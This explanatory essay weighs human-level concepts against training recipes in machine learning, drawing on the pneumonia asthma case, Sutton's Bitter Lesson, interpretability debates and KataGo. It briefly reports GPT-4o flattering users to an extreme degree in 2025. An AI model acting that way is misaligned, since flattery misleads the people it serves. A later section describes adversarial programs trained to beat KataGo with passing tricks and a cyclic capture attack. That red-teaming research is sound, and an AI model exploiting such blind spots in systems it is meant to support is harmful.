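# Should AI research be guided by human-level concepts or by engineering data and architecture?

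## Two approaches and the terms they share

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn their behaviour from data rather than from line-by-line instructions. Researchers disagree about what should guide their work. Some start from human-level concepts, meaning concepts that people already have and can name, such as "dog", "king safety" in chess, or "deception". (The term does not refer to human-level intelligence.) They design systems around these concepts or look for them inside finished systems. Others think researchers should focus on the training recipe, which is the data, architecture, objective and learning rule that together produce a trained system. The two approaches are compatible in principle, and much of the dispute is about how to divide limited effort between them. Both sides can cite a medical project from the 1990s in their support.

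### The asthma rule

Doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted to lower the cost of treating pneumonia. If a program could identify patients who were very unlikely to die, doctors could treat them at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. Each record held 46 variables, including age, blood pressure, chest X-ray findings and whether the patient had asthma. The group built its models from 9,847 records and tested them on the other 4,352.

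*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes one of the methods, which produced rules that anyone could read. One program generated a large pool of "if ... then" rules, and a second kept the subset with the lowest penalty for mistakes. A wrong "low risk" was penalized up to 80 times as heavily as a wrong "high risk". A typical rule classified patients as low risk if they were under 23 and had a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5.

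Another rule put pneumonia patients with a history of asthma at lower risk of death than other patients, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) described the case two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others. The pattern in the records was real, but a program that used it to decide who could go home would have sent away the patients whom hospital treatment had been saving.

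The intensive-care explanation is the doctors' plausible interpretation of the pattern, not a measured result. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project's neural networks, says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the team asked the doctors, who thought it over and said this was probably the explanation. They also guessed that people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* attributes the pattern to a single hospital's policy, which is too narrow because Caruana and colleagues found the same pattern in the records from all 78 hospitals.

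The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, whose workings nobody could interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds up weighted variables. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing yields 0.5.) On the 14,199 records the lead was only about 0.02. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could fix this by changing one number. The team knew ways to fix the networks for asthma too, but Caruana and colleagues explain that it worried about what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might then advise sending them home.

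People who favour human-level concepts can say that the word "asthma", sitting in a readable rule, let the team see the fault at a glance. Accuracy on the test records could not have exposed it. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same care, so a model that exploited the pattern scored better for doing so. Caruana and colleagues later strengthened this case by fitting a newer kind of readable model to the old data. It has the form

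log-odds of death = constant + one curve per variable + a few terms for pairs of variables,

so a doctor can look at each curve separately and redraw it. The asthma pattern turned up again, along with two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so readability cost no accuracy here. That is encouraging, but the data consisted of 46 columns that already had names. Pixels do not come with names.

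People who favour the training recipe can answer that the fault lay in the data, and Caruana himself says so. Ambrosino and colleagues had identified the general weakness without looking inside any model. Every record came from a hospital patient, so a model built on them relies on the assumption that people who rarely die in hospital would rarely die at home. Several of the repairs the team considered were changes to the data, such as retraining without asthma patients. A follow-up, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), went further by using 2,287 patients treated either in hospital or at home and counting severe complications and some intensive-care admissions as bad outcomes alongside death. A neural network again predicted best.

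The two claims are compatible. The ideal dataset would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but the 1997 study calls such a trial unethical, so better data is not always available. Calling the data faulty is also slightly too simple. As Caruana points out, an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care would be right to use the asthma pattern. The pattern becomes an error only when someone uses it to decide who gets that care.

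### Networks and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The pneumonia network of 1997 was tiny. It had 63 inputs (the 46 variables, 17 of which went in twice, as a raw number and as a range), a middle layer of eight units and a single output for the risk of death. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a smooth curve σ:

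h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + w₆₃x₆₃ + b)

The network had about 600 weights, compared with over 60 million in AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the values of h, the network's internal activity, differ from patient to patient.

Training sets the weights. The learning program feeds in one patient's record, compares the output with what happened (0 for survival, 1 for death) and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

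new weight = old weight − learning rate × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

Suppose the network gives a patient with asthma a 0.3 risk of death, and the patient survived. The correction lowers the output for similar patients. Over 20,000 passes through thousands of records, such corrections can produce a network that treats asthma as protective, although no programmer wrote a rule about asthma.

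The middle layer turns 63 inputs into eight numbers that make the prediction easier. These numbers are a learned representation, the pattern of internal activity that a trained network uses to encode information about its input. Two patients with very different charts but similar prospects may get nearly the same eight numbers.

A feature is a single unit or direction in a learned representation that tracks one property. A direction is a fixed mixture of units, such as 0.7 of one minus 0.4 of another, whose total rises with the property. (In the pneumonia papers, "feature" means an input value such as "age over 80".) Nautilus reports that Jason Yosinski, a computer scientist who built a tool for watching image networks at work, found a unit that responded to his face in a webcam picture. A researcher's name for a feature is a hypothesis. In the same article, Cynthia Rudin of Duke University,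 who builds readable rule-based models, doubts that anyone can be sure a "face" unit detects faces, because many explanations may fit a complex model.

Researchers can test whether a representation contains certain information by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input and detects one property. For the pneumonia network, they could record the eight middle values for several thousand patients and train a probe to identify, from those values alone, which patients had asthma. Success on new patients would show that the values contain this information, but not that the network uses it to predict death.

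Steering gets closer to that by adding a direction to a network's internal activity, or subtracting one, to change its behaviour. If adding an "asthma" direction to the activity for a patient without asthma lowers the predicted risk, the direction affects the output. The pneumonia team had no such result. It inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern because the rule program had. Probes and steering are both methods of interpretability, the research that explains a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it.

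A black-box method uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, a tester can run one patient's record through the network with asthma marked "no" and again with asthma marked "yes", then compare the two risks. The team could have done this for all 46 variables, on many patients, which somewhat weakens the case that only a readable model could have exposed the fault. Checking pairs of variables would have meant 1,035 combinations, which is still feasible. For a network that reads free text, nobody can list the inputs to vary, so the tester has to think of the right question.

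Work on training recipes has its own characteristic tool. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and the computing power spent on training. A simple version for data alone is

error = c + a × D^(−b)

where D is the number of training examples and a, b and c come from fitting the curve to small training runs. With b = 0.5, four times as much data halves the part of the error above the floor c. Cooper and colleagues took a step towards this in 1997, when they trained networks on between 100 and 6,000 patients and saw little improvement beyond about 3,000. They fitted no formula, so what they had was a learning curve. A scaling law fitted to those records would have forecast the error rate on similar records, and it would have been silent about asthma, for the same reason that the test score was.

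### Building in, training toward, reading out

The question "Should human-level concepts guide the work?" lumps together at least three different activities, and people often use an argument about one of them against another.

Designers build a concept in when they write it into the system before learning starts. In the pneumonia project, medical experts divided each continuous measurement into ranges they considered clinically meaningful. For heart rate, the ranges were up to 124 beats a minute, 125 to 150, and 151 or more. Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" is the best-known argument against building in human knowledge.

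Training toward a concept changes what a network is rewarded for learning. The designers add labels or an extra objective so that the network has to represent something people can name. The best network in the 2005 pneumonia study is a mild example because its designers trained it to predict related outcomes as well as the main one. They also changed the training objective in another way, so its performance cannot be attributed entirely to the extra outcomes. A stronger example is Steerling-8B, a language model whose developers trained it to use named concepts.

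Reading a concept out means using a probe or some other tool, after training, to check whether anything inside the network corresponds to a concept such as "asthma" or "deception". The network need not have been designed or trained with that concept in mind.

A person can consistently reject building in and accept reading out. Someone may believe that hand-made chess knowledge only holds a program back and still want a probe that detects deception in a language model. Caruana and colleagues come close to this combination in a single paper. They argue that people must be able to inspect and edit what a medical model has learned, and a doctor's concept of asthma made their model's most dangerous pattern recognisable. They also report that the model predicted slightly worse, losing about 0.01 of AUC, when they gave it the experts' ranges instead of the raw measurements.

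The two approaches disagree on three questions, which arise in cases ranging from Go programs to safety audits of language models. The first is whether human-level concepts help researchers or mislead them. "Asthma" helped in Pittsburgh, but it was already a column in the data, whereas a label such as "face" for a unit in an image network is the researcher's own guess. The second is whether systems can succeed when nobody supplies such concepts, or when the network's own representation contains nothing that matches them. The third is whether safety and control require reading what a network has learned, or whether better data and well-chosen black-box tests would be enough. The Pittsburgh team faced this third question with a network of about 600 weights and decided that using it was too risky.

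## The argument for studying how networks are trained

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that researchers' knowledge of a problem matters less, in the long run, than methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. Set out as premises, his argument runs roughly like this:

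1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so within slightly more than the length of a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
2. Search (trying out many possibilities) and learning can make use of almost any amount of extra computation.
3. Knowledge that researchers write in by hand improves a system at first, but the gains level off, and the added complication makes it harder for the system to use more computation.
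4. Time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other.

Researchers who want lasting progress should therefore work on search and learning, and leave their own knowledge of the domain out.

### History and complexity in "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton's evidence comes from four fields. In chess and later in Go, large-scale search and learning beat programs that relied on expert knowledge. In speech recognition, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that needed much more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced earlier programs written to look for edges or simple solid shapes.

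The record is impressive, but Sutton picked the four fields in hindsight, and he does not count the problems on which hand-built knowledge still works better. The pneumonia project, which is not on his list, modestly supports his third premise, because the experts' clinical ranges made the later readable model slightly worse. The project also exposes a gap in his first premise, because cheaper computers would not have supplied data on patients treated at home, which the hospital records lacked.

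Near the end of the essay, Sutton also argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. He says they should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

This complexity claim and the history could each be true without the other. Suppose a speech recogniser trained only on recordings and transcripts ends up with units that respond to particular phonemes. The history would still hold, because nobody supplied the phonemes, but the complexity claim would be somewhat weaker, because a simple human idea would describe part of what the network had learned. Settling the complexity claim therefore requires examining what successful systems have learned, which a record of past successes doesn't show. The claim is also in some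 tension with Sutton's account of computer vision, where he allows that modern networks build in "certain kinds of invariances". One of these is the symmetry that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture.

### Sutton on language models

Many people have taken the essay as a reason to build ever larger language models. Dwarkesh Patel raised this reading in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, and Sutton only partly accepted it. He answered that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", since they learn from text that people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method built on human knowledge being surpassed. He also called the lesson an empirical observation about one 70-year period and said it need not hold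 for the next 70 years.

Sutton had already described the alternative in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), written with David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs. They argue that human data will run out as a source of improvement and that human judgement limits what a system can learn. If an expert rates each proposed action before anyone tries it, the system can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, meaning signals from the world, such as an exam result or the measured strength of a new material.

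Silver and Sutton extend the argument to thought. A system trained to reason as people did 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got beyond each of these only through contact with the world, and Silver and Sutton think more efficient ways of reasoning than human language surely exist. If they are right, a researcher who looks for human-level concepts inside a very capable system may find fewer of them as the system improves. But they offer this view as a prediction, and their main example gives it mixed support. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, generated about a hundred million proofs itself, but it started from around a hundred thousand written by human mathematicians.

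Human-level concepts also return through the reward. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to "improve my fitness", and a second network turns the request into a score based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback then corrects the score. "Fitness" is an ordinary human concept, and the arrangement depends on the second network's score measuring it correctly.

Patel asked why developers should not start with a language model and add experience afterwards. Sutton replied that nothing rules this out in principle, but that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly. Developers have gone ahead anyway. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data, says that reinforcement learning was part of more than half of the company's training work, up from probably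 less than a quarter six months earlier. This is the company's own figure and covers only its own business. Sutton has since given some ground. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports that he counts Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model, among the systems capable of true discovery, because running the code shows whether an idea works.

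Sutton remains dissatisfied with the learning rule. He co-founded the company Oak Lab in 2026, and The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes him calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas". Someone who follows Sutton on training should therefore work on how networks learn and not expect size alone to be enough.

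### The human work inside general methods

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied to Sutton's essay about a week after it appeared. He argued that "general" methods contain a great deal of human ingenuity and that Sutton had overlooked it because it sits in a different place. His first example is the convolutional network, the standard design for labelling images at the time. Each unit in such a network computes

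h(i, j) = σ(sum over a and b of w(a, b) × x(i + a, j + b))

where x holds the brightness of each pixel and (i, j) is a position in the picture. The weights w are the same at every position, so a detector that works in one corner works everywhere. A unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 grey image would need 50,176 weights, whereas a 3-by-3 filter needs nine. People chose this design because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the idea back to cats. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a bar of light at one place and angle, and others that respond to the same bar at several nearby places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built both kinds into the forerunner of today's convolutional networks.

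Brooks is right that this is built-in knowledge, and that part of it came from looking inside a brain. But it is knowledge about pictures in general. Nobody had to define "dog". His estimate of what it would cost to do without has also aged badly. He thought that making a network learn this invariance for itself would raise the computation by many orders of magnitude. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite comparisons in which transformers, an architecture that came from language processing, match convolutional networks on images when both get the same computation, data and training methods. (A vision transformer still cuts the picture into patches and processes each with the same weights, so it does not start from nothing.)

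Brooks's second example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which a network trained for driving misclassified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and they see the same red in sunlight and shade. Pixel values change with the light, and the network had not learned to correct for that. If engineers solve the problem by collecting and labelling more pictures, Brooks thinks they are putting in the same knowledge indirectly, which he calls "sleight of hand".

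That seems fair as a point about human effort, but the two routes affect the system differently. An engineer who programs a colour-correction stage decides how the network will represent colour, while one who adds labelled pictures leaves that to training. Sutton could accept most of this. He told Patel that when networks generalise well, "the researchers did it", by trying one design after another until something worked.

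Brooks wants researchers to count everything a method requires, including labels, architecture and electricity. He notes that a self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for computation, while a human brain needs about 20. Sutton now seems to share his concern about power use, since Oak Lab's long-term goal is a system with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts.

### Why a trained network may have no short description

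Sutton asserted that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex but did not argue for this at length. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) provides an argument. Lillicrap and Kording begin with a network that learns to recognise objects and can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code. Researchers understand that code well enough to teach it to students, and they can inspect every weight of the trained network. Yet nobody can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to its millions of weights.

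Lillicrap and Kording think that, so far at least, people have needed a compact description of a thing before they could be said to understand it in any meaningful way. Tic-tac-toe has such a description, since a player who follows three rules never loses, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. Lillicrap and Kording estimate that Go has 10^1600 reasonably likely games, counting 800 moves with 100 options each, so advice that eliminates half of them still leaves about 10^1599.7. They also think that the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that however many a player has learned, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information. Writers of Go books have long tried to condense the game, mostly without success.

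The number of possible games of Go doesn't by itself show that Go lacks a short description. Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have arbitrarily many possible games, yet one short arithmetic rule gives perfect play. Many people have looked for a short description of Go without finding one, which is decent evidence that none exists, but not proof. Lillicrap and Kording say only that no compact description is known.

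Their explanation for vision and language is more convincing. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so any system that knows them has to store them separately. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and seem to know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. Most of what a capable network contains is therefore information about the world, which does not compress well. Engineers have shrunk networks that label photographs, but not readily below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, still far more than anyone can read.

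The procedure that produced the network, which consists of its architecture, objective and learning rule, can still be described briefly. According to Lillicrap and Kording, this procedure is also the useful part, because researchers can vary it and apply it to new problems. Someone who had only the finished weights and didn't know how training works could do little except run the network on the task it already performs. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

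One problem with using this argument to support studying the training recipe is that the recipe includes the data, which Lillicrap and Kording say nobody can communicate. The training program for the 1997 pneumonia network would fit on a few pages, but the asthma pattern was in the 9,847 patient records. A person who understood every line of the program would have learned nothing about that pattern. Understanding the program helps people build another network, but it is a poor way to find out what this one has learned.

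Lillicrap and Kording also answer a common objection from physics, that a few quantities might be enough to understand a brain or a network, just as temperature and pressure are enough to predict and control a gas without tracking every atom. They reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of everything since birth. They add that a short model could not do the brain's job, because it would have to leave out incompressible facts that the job requires. They concede that a "lossy" model, one that discards detail, might help to predict something specific, such as eye movements, and that researchers may one day understand a network trained on photographs.

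### The complex-systems argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott raise similar doubts in the field of AI safety. They criticise attempts to explain a network's behaviour by tracing the particular units and connections responsible for it. They argue that large networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly and no single part reveals the behaviour of the whole. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists rarely explain a decision neuron by neuron.

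They add a version of the compressibility argument. The weights of an advanced model fill a file measured in terabytes, while a person can work with about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte and at least a billion times smaller. If a paragraph did capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A summary also loses the unusual cases first, and safety risks often arise in those cases.

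Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field's record is poor. One example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2020 researchers set some of a network's layers to random values and found that the maps barely changed, so the maps could not have shown much about what the network had learned.

They recommend representation engineering rather than a return to the training recipe. This means finding patterns of activity across many units that correspond to a property such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. It is a top-down form of steering, and it depends on human-level concepts from the start. Their own objection also applies to it, because a single pattern for "honesty" is a drastic summary of whatever a model does when it tells the truth, and it too may fail in unusual cases. They could answer that the pattern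 only has to work when someone tests it. That's a reasonable answer, but researchers who trace individual units can give it as well.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, defends the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). To people who think that networks are too complex to explain, he replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed, and that biologists have not given up on a harder problem. This does not fully answer Lillicrap and Kording, who agree that researchers can observe everything in a network but worry about how much there is to understand.

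Potts's argument against the Bitter Lesson is stronger. The lesson's followers assume that anything researchers learn from inspecting a network will lead to another hand-built, specialised fix. Potts gives a counterexample from the transformer, which needs a way to mark word order. Researchers studied where the original method fell short, partly by examining what trained models had learned, and replaced it with methods that handled much longer texts. They did not build any facts about language into the new methods. Potts calls this interpretability "in a broad sense", which would include almost any careful study of a model. Still, insights from inspecting a model can improve a general method, and nothing in Sutton's history contradicts this.

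When the chatbot model GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed it with further training and new instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody analysed its internal activity to find or fix the problem. Potts acknowledges that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when such tests are no longer enough.

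### A mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues propose a way to connect the study of training with the study of what networks contain. They think a theory of deep learning is emerging that will resemble physics, and they call it "learning mechanics". It would predict broad quantities, such as the error or the overall geometry of a representation, but not individual weights.

One of their examples concerns the learning rate, written η, which sets the size of each training step. Suppose the error depends on a single weight θ and has the shape of a bowl, ½sθ², where s measures how steeply the bowl curves. The slope at θ is sθ, so one training step gives

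new θ = θ − η × sθ = (1 − ηs) × θ

If the curvature s is less than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, θ moves towards the bottom of the bowl. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom and lands further from it than the last. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. In experiments on real networks with millions of weights, the steepest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there while the error keeps falling. This is surprising because training might be expected either to stay well below the limit or to diverge. Theorists can now explain much of why the process stabilises.

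Some of these regularities concern how networks represent their inputs. Late in training, a network that sorts images into classes tends to represent all its examples of one class as a tight cluster in its last layer, with the centres of the clusters spread out evenly. With three classes, the centres form an equilateral triangle. Other results save money by letting engineers find a good learning rate on a narrow network and, if they scale the settings correctly, use it on a much wider one.

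These findings weaken Lillicrap and Kording's reply to the physicists, because networks do seem to have a few quantities like temperature, even though each unit has its own history. But none of the laws can perform the network's task, so the reply still holds on that narrower point. The triangle is the same whether the three classes are cats, dogs and horses or three types of tumour, and it doesn't show which features the network uses to identify a tumour. Simon and colleagues accept that a mechanics of learning will be too low-level to answer questions of meaning on its own, so they want it to complement interpretability as physics complements biology.

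Simon and colleagues' most useful suggestion for interpretability is to test its assumptions. Researchers who look for concepts in networks commonly assume that a feature corresponds to a direction and that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. They could use a theory of training to work out when networks should develop such features. This is mostly a plan for now, and Simon and colleagues themselves write that theory plays little role in the everyday practice of deep learning.

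### One answer or the whole network

Much of the case against looking inside networks depends on what counts as "understanding". Lillicrap and Kording think a useful intermediate description would let a programmer write a strong Go player or image recogniser directly, without any training. The doctors in Pittsburgh only needed to know whether a model treated asthma as protective, which is a yes-or-no question. A question about a network's weights can have a short answer even if a terabyte of weights can't be summarised in a paragraph. Lillicrap and Kording concede this in their remark about eye movements, and Simon and colleagues make the same point about theory when they defend "local theories" that explain one piece of a system well.

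It is hard to find a short answer that holds for every patient. In logistic regression, asthma changes the log-odds of death by the same amount for every patient. In a neural network, switching asthma from "no" to "yes" can raise the predicted risk for one patient and lower it for another. The average change over several thousand patients is a good short answer, and the team could check it on new patients, but it could still be wrong for the very old or for patients with a rare combination of illnesses.

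Hendrycks and Hiscott's examples include two failures of this kind. In 2021 researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated a single neuron in the language model BERT and saw a clear pattern, but on a different dataset the neuron responded to quite different sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding a group of units that seemed to handle one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the units did worse at it after a slight change in the task's format. These failures are good reasons to distrust an explanation until someone has tested it on new kinds of input. They don't show that only a description of the whole network would be adequate, since a further test was enough to expose the problem in each case.

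A sample of patients can show whether a network usually treats asthma as protective, because that is a question about an average. Whether there is any patient the network would wrongly send home is harder to answer. It sounds like a question about one patient, but it depends on everything the network might do. Even if all 46 variables in the pneumonia records had been simple yes-or-no entries, they would have allowed about 70 trillion different patients. The readable model that Caruana and colleagues later fitted to the same data can still be checked, because a doctor who has examined every curve and every paired term has seen everything that can enter any patient's score. An ordinary language model can't be checked this way, so people who want a guarantee about its rarest behaviour are asking for something much closer to the complete description that Lillicrap and Kording doubted anyone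 could give.

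## Go and chess programs with and without human knowledge

Go is a fairly clean test of whether a program needs human-level concepts, because researchers have built strong Go programs with human games, without them, and with a few human concepts put back. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points, and whoever holds more of the board at the end wins. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, which are among the first things a beginner learns, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

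### From human games to self-play

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that made the breakthrough in Go, started from human play, although Sutton counts Go in his history as a win for search and learning. AlphaGo's designers trained a network to predict experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

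Silver and colleagues then left out the human games in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and random moves. After three days of training, it beat the earlier AlphaGo 100–0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The two programs differed in several ways, so this one match can't show how much AlphaGo Zero gained from dropping the human games, but it does show that a program can play at a superhuman level without them. A successor, AlphaZero, achieved comparable results in chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

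Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the details of the method for KataGo, an open-source program that follows the same plan:

1. The program plays against itself. Before choosing a move it runs a search made up of hundreds of playouts. Each playout follows one line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. The network evaluates that position. It outputs a probability for every possible move and an estimate of who will win, and both guide the playouts that follow.
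3. After the game, the training program adjusts the network to predict two things about each recorded position: how the search divided its playouts among the moves, and who won.
4. The new network replaces the old one if it passes a test (in KataGo's case, winning at least 100 of 200 games against it), and the loop starts again.

At each step of a playout, the search follows the move with the highest score:

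score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network first gave it, n is the number of playouts through it, and N is the total number of playouts through all the moves. Suppose N is 100. A likely move with P = 0.6, V = 0.50 and n = 80 scores 0.58. An unlikely move with P = 0.1, V = 0.45 and n = 3 scores 0.73, so it gets the next playout even though its V is lower. Its bonus shrinks with every playout, and the search soon stops choosing it unless V rises.

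The training step reduces this error:

error = −1.5 × log(q) − sum over moves of π(m) × log p(m) + a small penalty on large weights

Here q is the probability the network gave to the actual result, π(m) is the share of playouts the search spent on move m, and p(m) is the network's own probability for that move. The first term is about 0.16 if the network gave the eventual winner a 90% chance, and about 2.1 if it gave the winner 25%. The program can improve without anyone telling it what a strong position looks like, because the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network improves by imitating the search, and the next search then starts from better guesses.

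### What KataGo gained from knowledge of Go

This method required a lot of computing power. According to Wu, DeepMind's main AlphaZero run for Go used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips for several days, or about 41 chip-years. Facebook's replication, ELF OpenGo, took about 74 graphics-chip (GPU) years. KataGo surpassed ELF after 19 days on at most 28 GPUs of the same type, or about 1.4 GPU-years, which Wu describes as a 50-fold reduction in computation.

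KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games, but Wu gave its network some information specific to Go. The inputs mark stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, stones the opponent can capture through a series of forced moves called a ladder, and areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again. Wu also trained the network to make extra predictions, including the final score and which player will own each point of the board.

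The ownership target deals with a weakness of plain self-play, where each game yields only one bit of information, the result. Suppose a player loses because it misjudged a group in one corner. A network trained only on the result needs many games to learn which part of the board mattered. With ownership as a target, the largest errors and corrections are in that corner.

Wu measured each technique's contribution by repeating the first two days of training without it and estimating how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

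| Component removed from KataGo | Specific to Go? | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the number of playouts from move to move | No | 1.37 times |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the training target | No | 1.25 times |
| Layers that summarise the whole board | No | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 1.30 times |
| Predicting ownership and score | Yes | 1.65 times |
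| Liberties and other Go-specific inputs, with two small rules about passing | Yes | 1.55 times |

Multiplied together, the savings from the four general techniques reduce computation by a factor of about 3.6, and those from the two Go-specific ones by about 2.6. All six give a factor of about 9, well short of the 50 in the comparison with ELF. Wu suspects that the short runs understate the benefit, since several techniques became more useful as training went on, and he attributes some of the remaining gap to engineering. The comparison with ELF also relies on a rough estimate of the computation each project used.

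The ownership and score targets were still helping at the end of the two-day runs, when the programs were about as strong as human professionals, so the runs showed no sign of the levelling-off that Sutton expects from built-in knowledge. He could still reasonably call a factor of 2.6 a head start that cheaper computers will erase. The kind of knowledge also matters. Wu added ownership and liberties, which follow directly from the rules, but no advice about strategy. He also draws a general lesson from the ownership result: when a target is made up of smaller events, training a network to predict those events too will probably help. Someone who works only on training recipes could apply that lesson without knowing anything about Go.

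### The groups that KataGo misjudges

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights, so the method was close to black-box.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead under the scoring rules in force. The researchers fixed this fault with a short hand-written rule containing a human concept: KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside its own completely safe territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

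Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures it.

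This cyclic attack won all 1,048 test games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo with 4,096 playouts per move, which is already much stronger than any human. With ten million playouts per move, which take over an hour even on expensive home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. In the games it lost, its estimate of its winning chances typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

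Yet the adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the adversary's game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. In normal play, the human needs the extra stones. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with two extra stones, after months of studying the program. He said afterwards that he still could not be confident of beating it consistently with that handicap.

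### How a network might miscount liberties

Wu proposed a hypothesis about the cause in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer could pass information only between neighbouring points (apart from a few layers that summarise the whole board). An easy way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone. In a straight row of four stones in the middle of an empty board, the end stones touch three empty points each and the middle ones two. The running total is 3, then 5, then 7, and finally 10, which is the correct count.

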